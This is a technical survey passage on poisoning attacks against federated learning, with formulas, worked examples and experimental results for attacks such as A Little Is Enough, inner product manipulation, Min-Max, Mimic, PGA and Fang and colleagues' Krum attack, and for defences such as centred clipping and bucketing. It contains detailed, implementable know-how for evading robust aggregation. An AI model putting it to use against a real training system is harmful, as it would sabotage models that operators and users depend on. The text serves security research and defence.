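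The number of honest values below the attacker's varies by chance, so the median equals the attacker's value in only a little over half of such coordinates. A hugely negative value would shift the median slightly further, by about $0.4\sigma$, but with the small value the same update also gets past rules that measure distances.

The formula above is Zhang and colleagues' version. The February 2019 preprint of *A Little Is Enough* divides by all $n$ clients instead of the $n-m$ honest ones, which in this example gives a bound of $36/50=0.72$ and a $z$ of 0.58. At that distance, only about 11 of the 38 honest values would lie further out, three too few for a majority, so dividing by $n-m$ fits the argument better.

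In their main experiments, Baruch and colleagues fixed $z$ at 1.5 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR10 instead of using either value. The formula gives about 0.36 for their MNIST setting, where 12 of 51 clients are compromised. They justified the larger numbers with an example where 24 of 50 clients are compromised and the preprint gives 1.75. Their results show that small, consistent shifts can do damage, but they don't test the formula. Later experiments have also tended to fix $z$. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses 1.5.

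On CIFAR10, with 20% of clients compromised, the model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative losses, since the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Under Krum, it would have ended at about 20%.

Krum did worst because it selects a single update and applies it unchanged. At $z=1$, a false update is about as close to the honest ones as they are to one another. The compromised clients also send identical vectors, so each vector has several neighbours at distance zero, which lowers its score. Even with 5% of clients compromised, the model lost 33% of its accuracy under Krum. Bulyan is vulnerable because it first selects a subset of the updates, and if the false ones are selected, their share of the subset can be twice their share of all clients.

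Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. With 24% of clients compromised and $z=1.5$, the average moves by only $0.36\sigma$. But an operator can't rely on averaging for protection. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attacker can cover both averaging and robust defences by having one client send a huge update and the rest use the subtle attack.

### Inner product manipulation

A Little Is Enough takes its direction from the spread of the honest updates and ignores which way they point. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, instead had every compromised client send the reverse of the honest average:

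$$u' = -\varepsilon\,\bar{u} = -\frac{\varepsilon}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} u_i$$

Zhang and colleagues print this formula without the division by $n-m$. With 40 honest clients, omitting the division would make an attack with the same $\varepsilon$ forty times as strong. The experiments in *Fall of Empires* use the mean.

The name refers to the inner product of the aggregate with the true gradient. If this product is negative, the step tends to increase the error. Guarantees for robust rules usually limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta argue that such a limit does little to restrict the aggregate's direction once the gradient has become short, though they don't dispute the guarantees themselves. For example, an aggregate that may lie up to 1 unit from an honest average of length 0.5 can point the opposite way.

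If the server takes a plain average, the attack works like sign flipping and needs a large $\varepsilon$. With 10 of 50 clients compromised, the step reverses only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 4. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the step keeps its direction and 78% of its length.

Krum, by contrast, is vulnerable when $\varepsilon$ is small. The squared distance between the false update and an honest one is about $S^2+(1+\varepsilon)^2\lVert\bar{u}\rVert^2$, compared with $2S^2$ between two honest ones. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the false update is closer whenever $\lVert\bar{u}\rVert$ is below about $0.91S$. This becomes more likely as training proceeds, because the average gradient shrinks while the noise in individual gradients remains. Once Krum selects the false update, it discards all the honest ones, and the model moves backwards. With $\varepsilon=10$, the false update would usually be too far away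 for Krum to select it.

*Fall of Empires* illustrates this with nine clients and a single coordinate. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three compromised ones send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to the four nearest other values, then returns the value with the lowest score. The score is 0.0244 for −0.1 and 0.0304 for the lowest-scoring honest value, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22. If the compromised clients had sent −1, their score would have been about 2, and Krum would have chosen an honest value.

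A large $\varepsilon$ works against the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two compromised clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. If there is one fewer compromised client than honest clients, the attacker can push the median down to the smallest honest value in every coordinate. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta prove that the expected result then has the wrong sign if the true gradient in each coordinate is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-m-1}$. With 12 of 25 clients compromised, this threshold is $0.29\sigma$.

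They tested the attack on CIFAR10 with 25 clients, of which 12 were compromised for the median and 11 for Krum. The median failed at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and at 10, and training stalled even at $\varepsilon=0$, where the compromised clients send only zeros. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they scaled it up, which made it easy for Krum to reject.

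These experiments gave the attacker nearly half of the clients and the true honest gradients, so they show what an attacker can do against the two rules in the worst case. The theorem about Krum has an even stricter condition, which for $\varepsilon=0.1$ requires more than 884 honest clients and almost as many compromised ones. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Krum failed in the experiment with 14 honest clients.

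### Momentum and centred clipping

Both attacks apply a small bias in every round, and the damage accumulates. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that a server can't eliminate this damage if it judges each round in isolation. Their result covers every method whose output would stay the same if someone reshuffled the clients' names in each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For some strongly convex problems, the remaining error is at least of the order of

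$$\frac{\alpha S^2}{c}$$

where $\alpha$ is the compromised fraction, $S^2$ limits the variance of an honest gradient, and $c$ measures how sharply the error surface curves. More rounds of training don't reduce it, even with IID data.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_k^t$, each client sends a running average:

$$v_k^t = \beta\,v_k^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_k^t$$

Such an average cancels most of the noise but preserves a constant bias. If $\beta=0.9$ and the model changes slowly, the standard deviation of an honest client's message falls to about 23% of its former value. An attacker who wants to stay $0.34$ standard deviations from the mean must then reduce the shift from $0.34\sigma$ to about $0.08\sigma$.

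The server combines these messages by centred clipping. It starts from a guess $v$ of the average, such as the previous round's aggregate, and computes

$$v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(v_k-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert v_k-v\rVert_2}\right)$$

With centred clipping, each client can move the result by at most $\tau/n$. The server doesn't have to compare clients in pairs, so the computation grows only in proportion to $n$. Clipping limits what a single message can do, but momentum is needed to deal with the accumulating bias. Without momentum, centred clipping also lost considerable accuracy to A Little Is Enough on CIFAR10.

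The defence assumes that the same clients remain compromised throughout training. If the attacker can switch to different clients in each round, as *Fall of Empires* allows, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those with a memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that operators register participants in advance to prevent clients from changing identities. That is feasible for banks or hospitals, but in a very large cross-device system a phone may take part only once, so even an honest phone has no earlier gradients to average.

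Momentum averages out the noise within each client, but when the data are non-IID it does not remove the differences between clients' data, and the attacker can hide within those too. In later experiments on non-IID MNIST, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against either attack.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

The scale is the weak point of the two earlier attacks. A fixed $z$ or $\varepsilon$ may be needlessly cautious in one round and conspicuous in the next. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore choose a direction $p$ and then look for the largest scale that still keeps the false update among the honest ones. In Min-Max, the false update may lie no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other:

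$$\max_i \lVert u'-u_i\rVert_2 \le \max_{i,j}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert_2$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert u'-u_i\rVert_2^2 \le \max_i\sum_j\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert_2^2$$

The indices run over the honest updates, or over the compromised clients' clean ones if the attacker has to estimate.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions: the reverse of the average ($-\bar{u}/\lVert\bar{u}\rVert$), the reverse of its signs ($-\mathrm{sign}(\bar{u})$), and the negative standard deviations ($-\sigma$), the direction used in A Little Is Enough. The best direction depends on the task. Under Krum, the first reduced the Purchase model's accuracy to that of random guessing but made the MNIST model more accurate. An attacker therefore has to test the directions beforehand on similar data.

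To find the scale $\gamma$, the attacker starts with a large value and checks whether the constraint holds. The attacker raises $\gamma$ if it does and lowers it if it doesn't, halving the size of the change each time until further changes are negligible. In the published algorithm, the first change is a quarter of the starting value and the next an eighth, so the changes add up to half and the search can never get below half of where it started. An implementation has to start close enough to the answer or take larger steps.

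Min-Sum doesn't need a search at all. For any vector $x$ and $h$ honest updates with average $\bar{u}$,

$$\sum_j\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 = h\,\lVert x-\bar{u}\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert u_j-\bar{u}\rVert^2$$

Applying this to both sides of the constraint leaves

$$\gamma\,\lVert p\rVert \le \max_i\lVert u_i-\bar{u}\rVert$$

so the false update may lie exactly as far from the average as the furthest honest update does. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter of the two attacks, but that depends on how the honest updates are arranged. If three of them form an equilateral triangle whose corners are 1 unit from the centre, Min-Sum always allows a distance of 1. Directly away from a corner, Min-Max allows only 0.73.

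Shejwalkar and Houmansadr mostly tested the attacks with 20% of clients compromised and one gradient per client per round. In one comparison on CIFAR10, where the attacker had to estimate the honest updates, their rule-agnostic attacks had an impact of up to 44.5 points, compared with 30.0 for A Little Is Enough. The paper also has stronger versions for attackers who know the aggregation rule.

*FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence, because the scale came out too small. The first direction shows how this can happen. It gives

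$$u'=-\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\lVert\bar{u}\rVert}-1\Big)\bar{u}$$

which is inner product manipulation with an automatically chosen $\varepsilon$. To reverse an average with 20% of clients compromised, $\varepsilon$ must exceed 4, so $\gamma$ must exceed $5\lVert\bar{u}\rVert$. Under Min-Sum, this is possible only if some honest update lies more than five times the average's length away from it. Single gradients can be that noisy. In FedAvg, much of the noise presumably cancels over a client's many local steps, so the honest updates spread less in relation to their average. An attack that does well in FedSGD may therefore do little in FedAvg.

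Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed DnC in response to their own attacks. It works because identical false updates add a lot of variance along one direction. If 20% of clients shift by a distance $S$ in the same direction, they add a variance of $0.16S^2$ along it. Honest updates with a total variance of $S^2$, spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, have only $S^2/d$ along any one. The false updates therefore stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most, even when their distances from the other updates look normal. Analysing all of the millions of parameters would take too much computation, so the server first reduces the number of dimensions.

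On IID data, DnC lowered the largest attack impact from 36.8 points under the best earlier rule to 6.1 for AlexNet on CIFAR10, and from 11.6 to 1.8 for Purchase. Both DnC figures come from an adaptive attack designed against it, which did more damage than the other attacks tested on DnC. Non-IID data weaken the argument, because honest clients with similar data can also differ strongly from the rest in a shared direction. This may explain why DnC failed on FEMNIST against attackers who knew the honest updates.

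### Mimic and bucketing

Mimic exploits differences between honest clients without distorting their updates. The attacker picks one honest client, and in every round each compromised client sends a copy of that client's update. With 5 of 25 clients compromised, six of the 25 updates come from one client's data.

Karimireddy and colleagues, who introduced the attack, first showed that some robust rules neglect minorities even when nobody attacks. They made MNIST imbalanced, so that each class had fewer examples than the one before, and divided it among 20 honest clients. With non-IID data, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Krum and the median had learned little beyond the two or three most common digits.

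Mimic creates such an imbalance where none existed. Suppose 10 honest clients send +1 in some coordinate and 10 send −1, so their average is 0. Five compromised clients then copy one of the honest clients that sends +1. The plain average rises only to 0.2, but the median becomes +1, the same as if the second group had sent nothing. If the attacker copies the same client throughout training, training keeps underweighting the same data.

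To copy an honest client, the attacker has to read its update before the round closes, which few attackers could do. An attacker without that access could let one compromised client train honestly and have the others copy its update. This requires the compromised clients to collude, and it gives too much weight to one client's data, just as copying an honest client does.

Each copy by itself is indistinguishable from a real client's update, which is why Karimireddy and colleagues say that a server can't filter the copies out. But a server that looked for duplicates would find six identical vectors unless the attacker added a little noise.

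The proposed defence, bucketing, has the server shuffle the updates, divide them into buckets of $s$, and average each bucket before applying its usual rule to the averages. In the example above, with $s=2$, about half of the buckets would contain one +1 and one −1 and so average 0. The median of the bucket averages would therefore usually be 0.

The table shows accuracy under Mimic on a balanced version of MNIST, with 5 of 25 clients compromised. RFA is the rule based on a geometric median.

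| Rule | IID | Non-IID | Non-IID with bucketing ($s=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| RFA | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Mimic has almost no effect on IID data, where all clients have much the same information. On non-IID data, bucketing brought RFA nearly back to its IID accuracy, but Krum remained far below its own. Centred clipping did almost as well without bucketing, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. It requires a suitable clipping radius $\tau$, which depends on how widely the honest updates spread. If $\tau$ is hard to determine, they suggest RFA with bucketing and momentum.

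The drawback of bucketing is that one false update can contaminate a whole bucket. If 5 of 25 clients are compromised and $s=2$, up to 5 of the 13 buckets are contaminated, or 38%. With $s=3$, up to 5 of 9 are, which is a majority. Shejwalkar's dissertation reports that resampling, an earlier version of bucketing, significantly weakened existing defences against his attacks when 20% of clients were compromised. Bucketing may therefore make a server more resistant to Mimic but less resistant to Min-Max.

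The benefit of bucketing also depends on the shuffle. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that bucketing can't guarantee any reduction in the differences between updates in the worst case, since an unlucky shuffle may put similar clients together. The paper proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. Mixing estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing in the paper's experiments.

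No method can remove the problem entirely, because the server can't tell a compromised client from an honest one with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient length below the order of $\alpha\zeta^2$, however long it trains. This bound no longer applies if one model is large enough to fit every client's data. The honest gradients then all approach zero towards the end of training, so their spread shrinks and malicious updates become harder to disguise.

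## How does an attacker design updates against a known defence?

An attacker who knows the server's aggregation rule can test a false update on a copy of the rule before sending it, see what the server would compute, and adjust the update until the result is as harmful as possible. Min-Max and Min-Sum instead limit a false update by the distances between honest updates, whichever rule the server uses.

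### The optimisation problem

Shejwalkar and colleagues write the attacker's problem in one round as

$$\max_{u' \in \mathbb{R}^d}\ \big\lVert \bar{u} - F(\underbrace{u',\dots,u'}_{m},\,u_1,\dots,u_h)\big\rVert_2, \qquad \bar{u}=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}u_i$$

All $m$ compromised clients send the false update $u'$. The vectors $u_1,\dots,u_h$ are the honest updates available to the attacker, which are all $n-m$ of them if the attacker can read every client's update, and otherwise the compromised clients' own clean updates. The average of these vectors, $\bar{u}$, stands for what the server would have obtained without an attack. $F$ is the server's actual rule, and the norm measures how far the attack moves the result. The data poisoning problem given earlier has the same form, except that the attacker had to find a dataset that would produce $u'$.

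This problem is hard to solve directly. The vector $u'$ has as many entries as the model has parameters, and Shejwalkar points out that robust rules are generally not differentiable. Krum's output, for example, jumps from one client's update to another's as the false update changes, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow. Attackers usually fix a direction instead and search only for the scale. The published attacks differ mainly in how they choose the direction.

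Distance is also an imperfect measure of harm. The vectors $0$ and $2\bar{u}$ are equally far from $\bar{u}$, but an aggregate of $0$ stops training while $2\bar{u}$ may speed it up. Fang and colleagues therefore maximise what they call the directed deviation:

$$\max\ s^{\top}\big(F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{attacked}}\big)$$

$F_{\text{clean}}$ and $F_{\text{attacked}}$ are the aggregates without and with the attack. Each entry $s_j$ is +1 if parameter $j$ would rise without the attack and −1 if it would fall, so a parameter adds to the total only if the attack pushes it against the direction it would have taken. Fang and colleagues also tried an undirected version. Both worked against Krum, but the directed one did substantially more damage under the trimmed mean and the median.

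### The trimmed mean in one coordinate

For the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues solve their optimization problem exactly. If a parameter would rise without the attack, every compromised client sends a value below the lowest honest one, and if it would fall, they send values above the highest. Any values beyond the honest range on the chosen side work equally well.

Suppose that two of ten clients are compromised and that the eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which have a mean of 1.05. The server discards the two lowest and two highest of the ten values it receives and averages the other six. The last two rows of the table use honest values with the same mean but four times the spread: 0.05, 0.45, 0.85, 0.85, 1.25, 1.25, 1.65 and 2.05.

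| Honest spread | Both false values | Values that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.983 |
| Original | −1,000 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.983 |
| Four times as wide | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.85, 0.85, 1.25, 1.25 | 0.933 |
| Four times as wide | 0 | 0.05, 0.45, 0.85, 0.85, 1.25, 1.25 | 0.783 |

The server discards both false values in the first row, but it also discards the two highest honest values, 1.2 and 1.3, without discarding any low honest values to offset them. MPAF shifts the trimmed mean in the same way. Sending −1,000 instead of 0.7 has the same effect, because the same six values remain. With the wider spread, 0.7 lies inside the honest range, so the attacker must send 0.05 or lower to get the full effect.

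The largest downward shift has a simple formula. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n-m$ honest values and $\bar{x}_{\text{top}}$ the mean of the $m$ highest, it is

$$\frac{m}{n-2m}\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{top}}-\bar{x}\big)$$

In the example, this gives a shift of $\tfrac{2}{6}(1.25-1.05)=0.067$, or 0.267 with the wider spread. The attacker's limit therefore depends on the compromised fraction and on how much the honest clients disagree. If the honest values were spread sixteen times as widely as at first, the shift would be 1.067, just enough to turn a mean of 1.05 negative.

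If honest values follow a normal distribution and 20% of clients are compromised, the attacker can shift the trimmed mean by at most about $0.42\sigma$. This is enough to reverse the change in every parameter whose average honest change is smaller than that. The median would move by about $0.32\sigma$. These shifts are consistent with Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the trimmed mean, which covers any false update. Fang and colleagues point out that such a guarantee ignores constant factors, so an error a hundred times as large would also satisfy it.

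Non-IID data raise the attacker's limit because they widen the spread of honest updates. With IID data, the spread and the limit both halve if each client computes its gradient on four times as many examples, but with non-IID data the differences between clients' distributions remain however many examples each client uses. On MNIST, Fang and colleagues found that error under their attacks on the trimmed mean and the median rose as the data became less IID. The error without an attack rose too, so only part of this increase is due to the attacker. Letting clients take more local training steps lowered the error, which Fang and colleagues attribute to more accurate and less diverse local models.

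The server can reduce the shift by trimming more. Removing three values at each end in the original example gives 1.0 instead of 0.983. Fang and colleagues saw the same tendency on MNIST, but heavier trimming also slightly raised the error when there was no attack, so an operator who doesn't expect an attack has a reason to trim less.

An attacker who can't read the honest updates has to estimate which way each parameter is moving and where the range of honest values ends. Fang and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the compromised clients' clean values and, for a parameter that seems to be rising, send values between $\mu_j-4\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j-3\sigma_j$. With 80 honest clients and normally distributed values, the probability that a sent value is below every honest one ranges from about 90% at $\mu_j-3\sigma_j$ to 99.8% at $\mu_j-4\sigma_j$. More extreme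 values would work equally well against the trimmed mean, but the server could detect them more easily.

The directions in which honest clients would move the parameters are harder to estimate. For a network on MNIST with 20% of clients compromised, the attacker got 72% of the directions right when the system had 50 clients and 76% when it had 100. Where the attacker guesses wrong, the false values push the parameter the way the honest clients would have moved it.

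### Getting Krum to select a false update

Under Krum, only the selected update counts. Fang and colleagues' attack sends

$$u' = -\lambda s$$

which moves every parameter by $\lambda$ against its honest direction, and looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects $u'$. The other compromised clients send almost the same vector in order to support it.

Of the $n-m-2$ neighbours that count towards the score of $u'$, $m-1$ are then near-copies of it and add almost nothing, so the score comes almost entirely from its distances to $n-2m-1$ honest updates. With 20 of 100 clients compromised, the score of $u'$ includes only 59 such distances, while an honest update's score includes 78 distances that are not close to zero.

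This lets the false update lie further from the honest average than the honest updates do. Suppose, as before, that the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2S^2$. An honest update then scores about $78\cdot 2S^2=156S^2$. A false update at distance $r$ from the honest average scores about $59(S^2+r^2)$, which is lower if $r$ is below $1.28S$. A single compromised client, with no other false updates to support its own, would have to stay within about $S$. With 40 of 100 clients compromised, the limit rises to about $2.3S$.

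To start the search, Fang and colleagues derive an upper bound on $\lambda$. The score of $u'$ is at least $n-2m-1$ times its squared distance to the nearest honest update, and to win, it can't exceed the lowest honest score. Let $q_i$ be the sum of squared distances from honest update $i$ to its $n-m-2$ nearest honest neighbours. Since $u'$ has length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, the triangle inequality gives

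$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\min_i q_i}{n-2m-1}}+\max_i\lVert u_i\rVert\right)$$

The attacker tries this value on a copy of Krum and halves it until Krum selects $u'$, or gives up once $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001. Because each failed trial halves $\lambda$, the search may stop at little more than half the largest value that would have worked. Finally, the attacker replaces the $m-1$ identical copies with random vectors within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $u'$, so that the server can't find them by looking for duplicates. The attack worked for a wide range of $\varepsilon$ but was stronger when $\varepsilon$ was small.

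### How much damage these attacks did

Each cell of the table gives a neural network's accuracy in Fang and colleagues' tests, first without the attack and then under it. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients and had to estimate the honest updates. CH-MNIST contains microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CH-MNIST |
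|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89% → 25% | 84% → 10% | 71% → 27% |
| Trimmed mean | 94% → 86% | 90% → 74% | 83% → 31% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94% → 72% | 91% → 79% | 83% → 43% |

Krum lost more accuracy than the other defences on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, as it did on CIFAR10 under A Little Is Enough, presumably for the same reason. In these experiments, the attacks became effective once more than 10 to 15% of clients were compromised.

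These figures describe the model at the end of training. When the operator instead kept the most accurate model from any round, the accuracy loss on MNIST under the median shrank from 22 points to 5, but under Krum it was still 59 points. Fang and colleagues chose the best model by its error on the test data, which a real operator could only approximate with a validation set.

They also tried a defence that the attacker had not planned for. The server measures how much each update raises the loss on 100 validation examples, removes the $m$ worst updates, and then applies its usual rule. For a simple classifier on MNIST, this lowered the error under the trimmed-mean attack from 23% to 12%, its level without an attack. Under the Krum attack, the error fell only from 72% to 58%. An update designed to pass one check can fail another, but these results may not hold for an attacker who knows about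 the validation step and includes it in the simulation.

### Taking the direction from the data

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's rule-aware attack of 2021 sends $u'=\bar{u}+\gamma p$ with the same three choices of $p$ as Min-Max, but the attacker sets $\gamma$ by the output of the server's rule. Shejwalkar's dissertation states the goal for each rule separately:

- **Krum:** the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum selects $u'$.
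- **Multi-Krum:** the largest $\gamma$ at which all $m$ false updates enter the set that the server averages.
- **Trimmed mean:** the $\gamma$ that moves the result furthest from $\bar{u}$.

An attacker pursuing the Multi-Krum goal exploits the fact that the server averages fewer updates than it receives. With 10 of 50 clients compromised, the server averages at most 27 updates. If these include all 10 false updates, the false share rises from 20% to 37%.

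This attack should be stronger than Fang and colleagues' because the attacker can choose the direction that works best for the dataset, and because the search raises the scale again after finding one that passes instead of stopping there. Later papers call Fang and colleagues' attack STAT-OPT, for its static direction, and the 2021 attack DYN-OPT. The STAT-OPT formula in *Back to the Drawing Board* contains an extra minus sign that would make the false update help training, so it is safer to use the formula from Fang and colleagues' paper when implementing the attack.

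Shejwalkar compared the two with IID data, 20% of clients compromised, and an attacker who knew the honest updates and the rule. The table gives attack impact in points. The CIFAR10 model is AlexNet, a convolutional network.

| Rule | CIFAR10, Fang and colleagues | CIFAR10, 2021 attack | Purchase, Fang and colleagues | Purchase, 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 21.8 | 43.6 | 6.0 | 61.3 |
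| Multi-Krum | 12.6 | 36.8 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.8 | 45.8 | 1.8 | 23.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.9 | 40.9 | 0.2 | 11.0 |

The 2021 attack did more damage in every case. The result for the trimmed mean is surprising because Fang and colleagues had already solved their one-round problem optimally, so a better solution to it can't explain the gap. Once the false values lie outside the honest range, the trimmed mean depends only on whether they are above or below it. An attacker who uses $p=-\bar{u}$ and a large scale would therefore produce the same aggregate as Fang and colleagues' attack.

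One possible explanation is that the direction $-\sigma$ pushes every parameter down in every round, whatever the honest clients do, while Fang and colleagues' direction flips whenever the honest direction flips. PoisonedFL showed how much a constant direction can add to the damage over many rounds. Whatever the cause, making the largest shift in each round evidently doesn't always do the most damage over training as a whole.

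### Projected gradient ascent

The directions so far come from the honest updates' average, signs or spread. None of them comes from checking which changes would actually make the model worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues do this in projected gradient ascent (PGA), which trains the model backwards:

1. Compute the compromised clients' clean updates and their average length $\tau$.
2. Start from the shared model $\theta^t$ and take steps that increase the loss on clean data, which gives a bad model $\theta'$.
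3. Take the difference $\theta'-\theta^t$ and rescale it to length $\tau$.
4. Multiply it by a range of factors from 1 upwards, run the server's rule on each version, and keep the factor that moves the aggregate furthest from $\bar{u}$.

If a client takes only one step, ascent is the exact reverse of honest training on the same data, and PGA amounts to sign flipping with a tuned scale. Over several steps, this is no longer true. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 c x^2$ in each of two parameters, both starting at $x=1$, and the learning rate times $c$ is 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Ten steps of descent move them by −0.65 and −0.10, while ten steps of ascent move them by +1.59 and +0.10. Ascent concentrates the change in the parameter where the loss rises most steeply, more than reversing an honest update would.

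The last step depends on the server's aggregation rule. Plain averaging has no defence to evade, so the attacker multiplies the update by an arbitrary large number such as $10^{20}$. For norm bounding, the attacker sets the update's length to exactly the server's threshold, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker knows. For Multi-Krum, the attacker looks for the largest scaling factor at which the server selects all the false updates. For the trimmed mean, the attacker runs the general search using the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule.

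The factors start at 1, so the search never tries an update shorter than the average clean one, even if a strict rule would reject anything longer. The published pseudocode also omits the line that stores the largest distance found so far. Without that line, the search would keep replacing the chosen factor as long as the aggregate differs from $\bar{u}$ at all, so an implementation has to add it.

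Shejwalkar and colleagues report that PGA outperforms the earlier model poisoning attacks. It needs clean data and several extra training passes in each round, and a compromised phone could supply both about as easily as it trains honestly.

### Newer clipping and filtering rules

The same approach extends to defences that appeared after these attacks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, design an untargeted attack on centred clipping, both with and without bucketing. "Learning" here means solving for the scale $\gamma$ and involves no trained attacker. The attacker takes an honest gradient $g$ and sends

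$$u' = g-\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \lVert u'\rVert_2\le\tau$$

with $\gamma$ as large as the clipping threshold $\tau$ allows. If $g$ itself is no longer than $\tau$, the solution follows from a quadratic equation:

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1+\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert_1^2+d\,(\tau^2-\lVert g\rVert_2^2)}}{d}$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The attacker therefore needs only $\tau$ and one honest gradient, which can come from a compromised client's clean data. An attacker who doesn't know $\tau$ can set a threshold of their own.

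Two features of this attack limit what we can conclude from it about centred clipping. First, Yang and colleagues describe the rule as shortening each gradient to length $\tau$, which is norm bounding. Karimireddy and colleagues' rule clips around a reference point and relies on worker momentum, so a malicious update would have to stay within $\tau$ of that point to avoid being clipped. Second, staying under the threshold gains the attacker little in itself, because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction.

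Yang and colleagues also attack FLAME, along with the filters MDAM and FLDetector, but they use backdoors. MDAM averages the $n-m$ momentums that lie closest together, and FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past ones and flags clients that repeatedly deviate. Their attacker starts from a malicious update and moves it towards the honest average until it would pass the filter. Yang and colleagues report that an untargeted attack based on the 2021 framework failed completely against all three filters. However, FLAME doesn't stop every untargeted attack, since PoisonedFL did damage under it.

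They have no tailored attack on FLDetector, because it depends on earlier rounds, which are difficult to include in a one-round optimisation. An update that passes in one round affects how the server will judge the same client in later rounds, so the attacker would have to plan ahead.

### Learning a policy for many rounds

Reinforcement learning suits such planning. A program repeatedly tries actions in an environment, receives a reward for their consequences, and learns a policy, a function that chooses an action for each situation. For an untargeted attacker, the situation includes the current shared model, the action is a false update, and the reward can be the rise in the model's loss. Unlike the one-round searches, a policy can choose an update that has a small effect in one round but leads to a larger one later.

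*Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) presents an attack of this kind. The attacker first estimates the distribution of the clients' data from successive versions of the shared model. The attacker then simulates a federated learning system with data from that distribution, trains a policy in the simulation, and applies the policy to the real system. The paper gives an upper limit on how much effectiveness the attack loses when the estimated distribution is wrong, and reports that the attack does significantly more damage than earlier ones.

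The simulator needs an aggregation rule, so the attacker must know or guess the real one. It also has to match the real system's number of clients, the share of them that the server samples, and the training settings, because a policy learned in a different system may not work in the real one.

### What the attacker has to simulate

The attacks differ greatly in how much of the system the attacker has to reproduce.

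| Attack | Source of the direction | What the attacker runs before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, trimmed mean | Signs of the honest change | Nothing beyond computing or estimating the honest range |
| Fang and colleagues, Krum | Signs of the honest change | Krum, once for each scale |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Average, signs or spread of honest updates | The server's rule, once for each scale |
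| PGA | Gradient ascent on clean data | Local training, then usually the server's rule for each factor |
| Yang and colleagues, centred clipping | Signs of one honest gradient | A check against the clipping threshold |
| Li, Sun and Zheng | Learned policy | A simulated system over many rounds |

An attacker who sees every honest update can easily run the rule. If an attacker has only the $m$ compromised clients' clean updates and runs the rule on these plus $m$ false ones, half of the simulated clients are compromised, a larger share than in the real system. A trimmed mean that removes $m$ values at each end would have nothing left to average. Krum's guarantee would not hold, and it might accept an update that the real server would reject.

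For Krum, Fang and colleagues start with a single false update among the $m$ clean ones. If Krum doesn't select it at any scale, they add a second copy, then a third, until Krum selects one. This uses as few false updates as possible, and it made the attack more effective. An attacker could instead simulate extra honest updates from the estimated mean and spread, but their quality would depend on how well the compromised clients represent the rest.

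The attacker also needs to know the rule's settings. A search against norm bounding needs the threshold, and one against Krum or the trimmed mean needs the value of $m$ that the operator assumed. In a cross-device system, the number of compromised clients in the server's sample changes from round to round, so the attacker would have to repeat the search each round and coordinate the selected clients before the round closes.

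Simulating the defence can take a lot of computation, but an approximation may be enough. In their targeted attack on Krum, Wei and colleagues simplified the comparison of distances, which cut computation by 73% and lowered the attacker's success rate only from about 90% to 87%.

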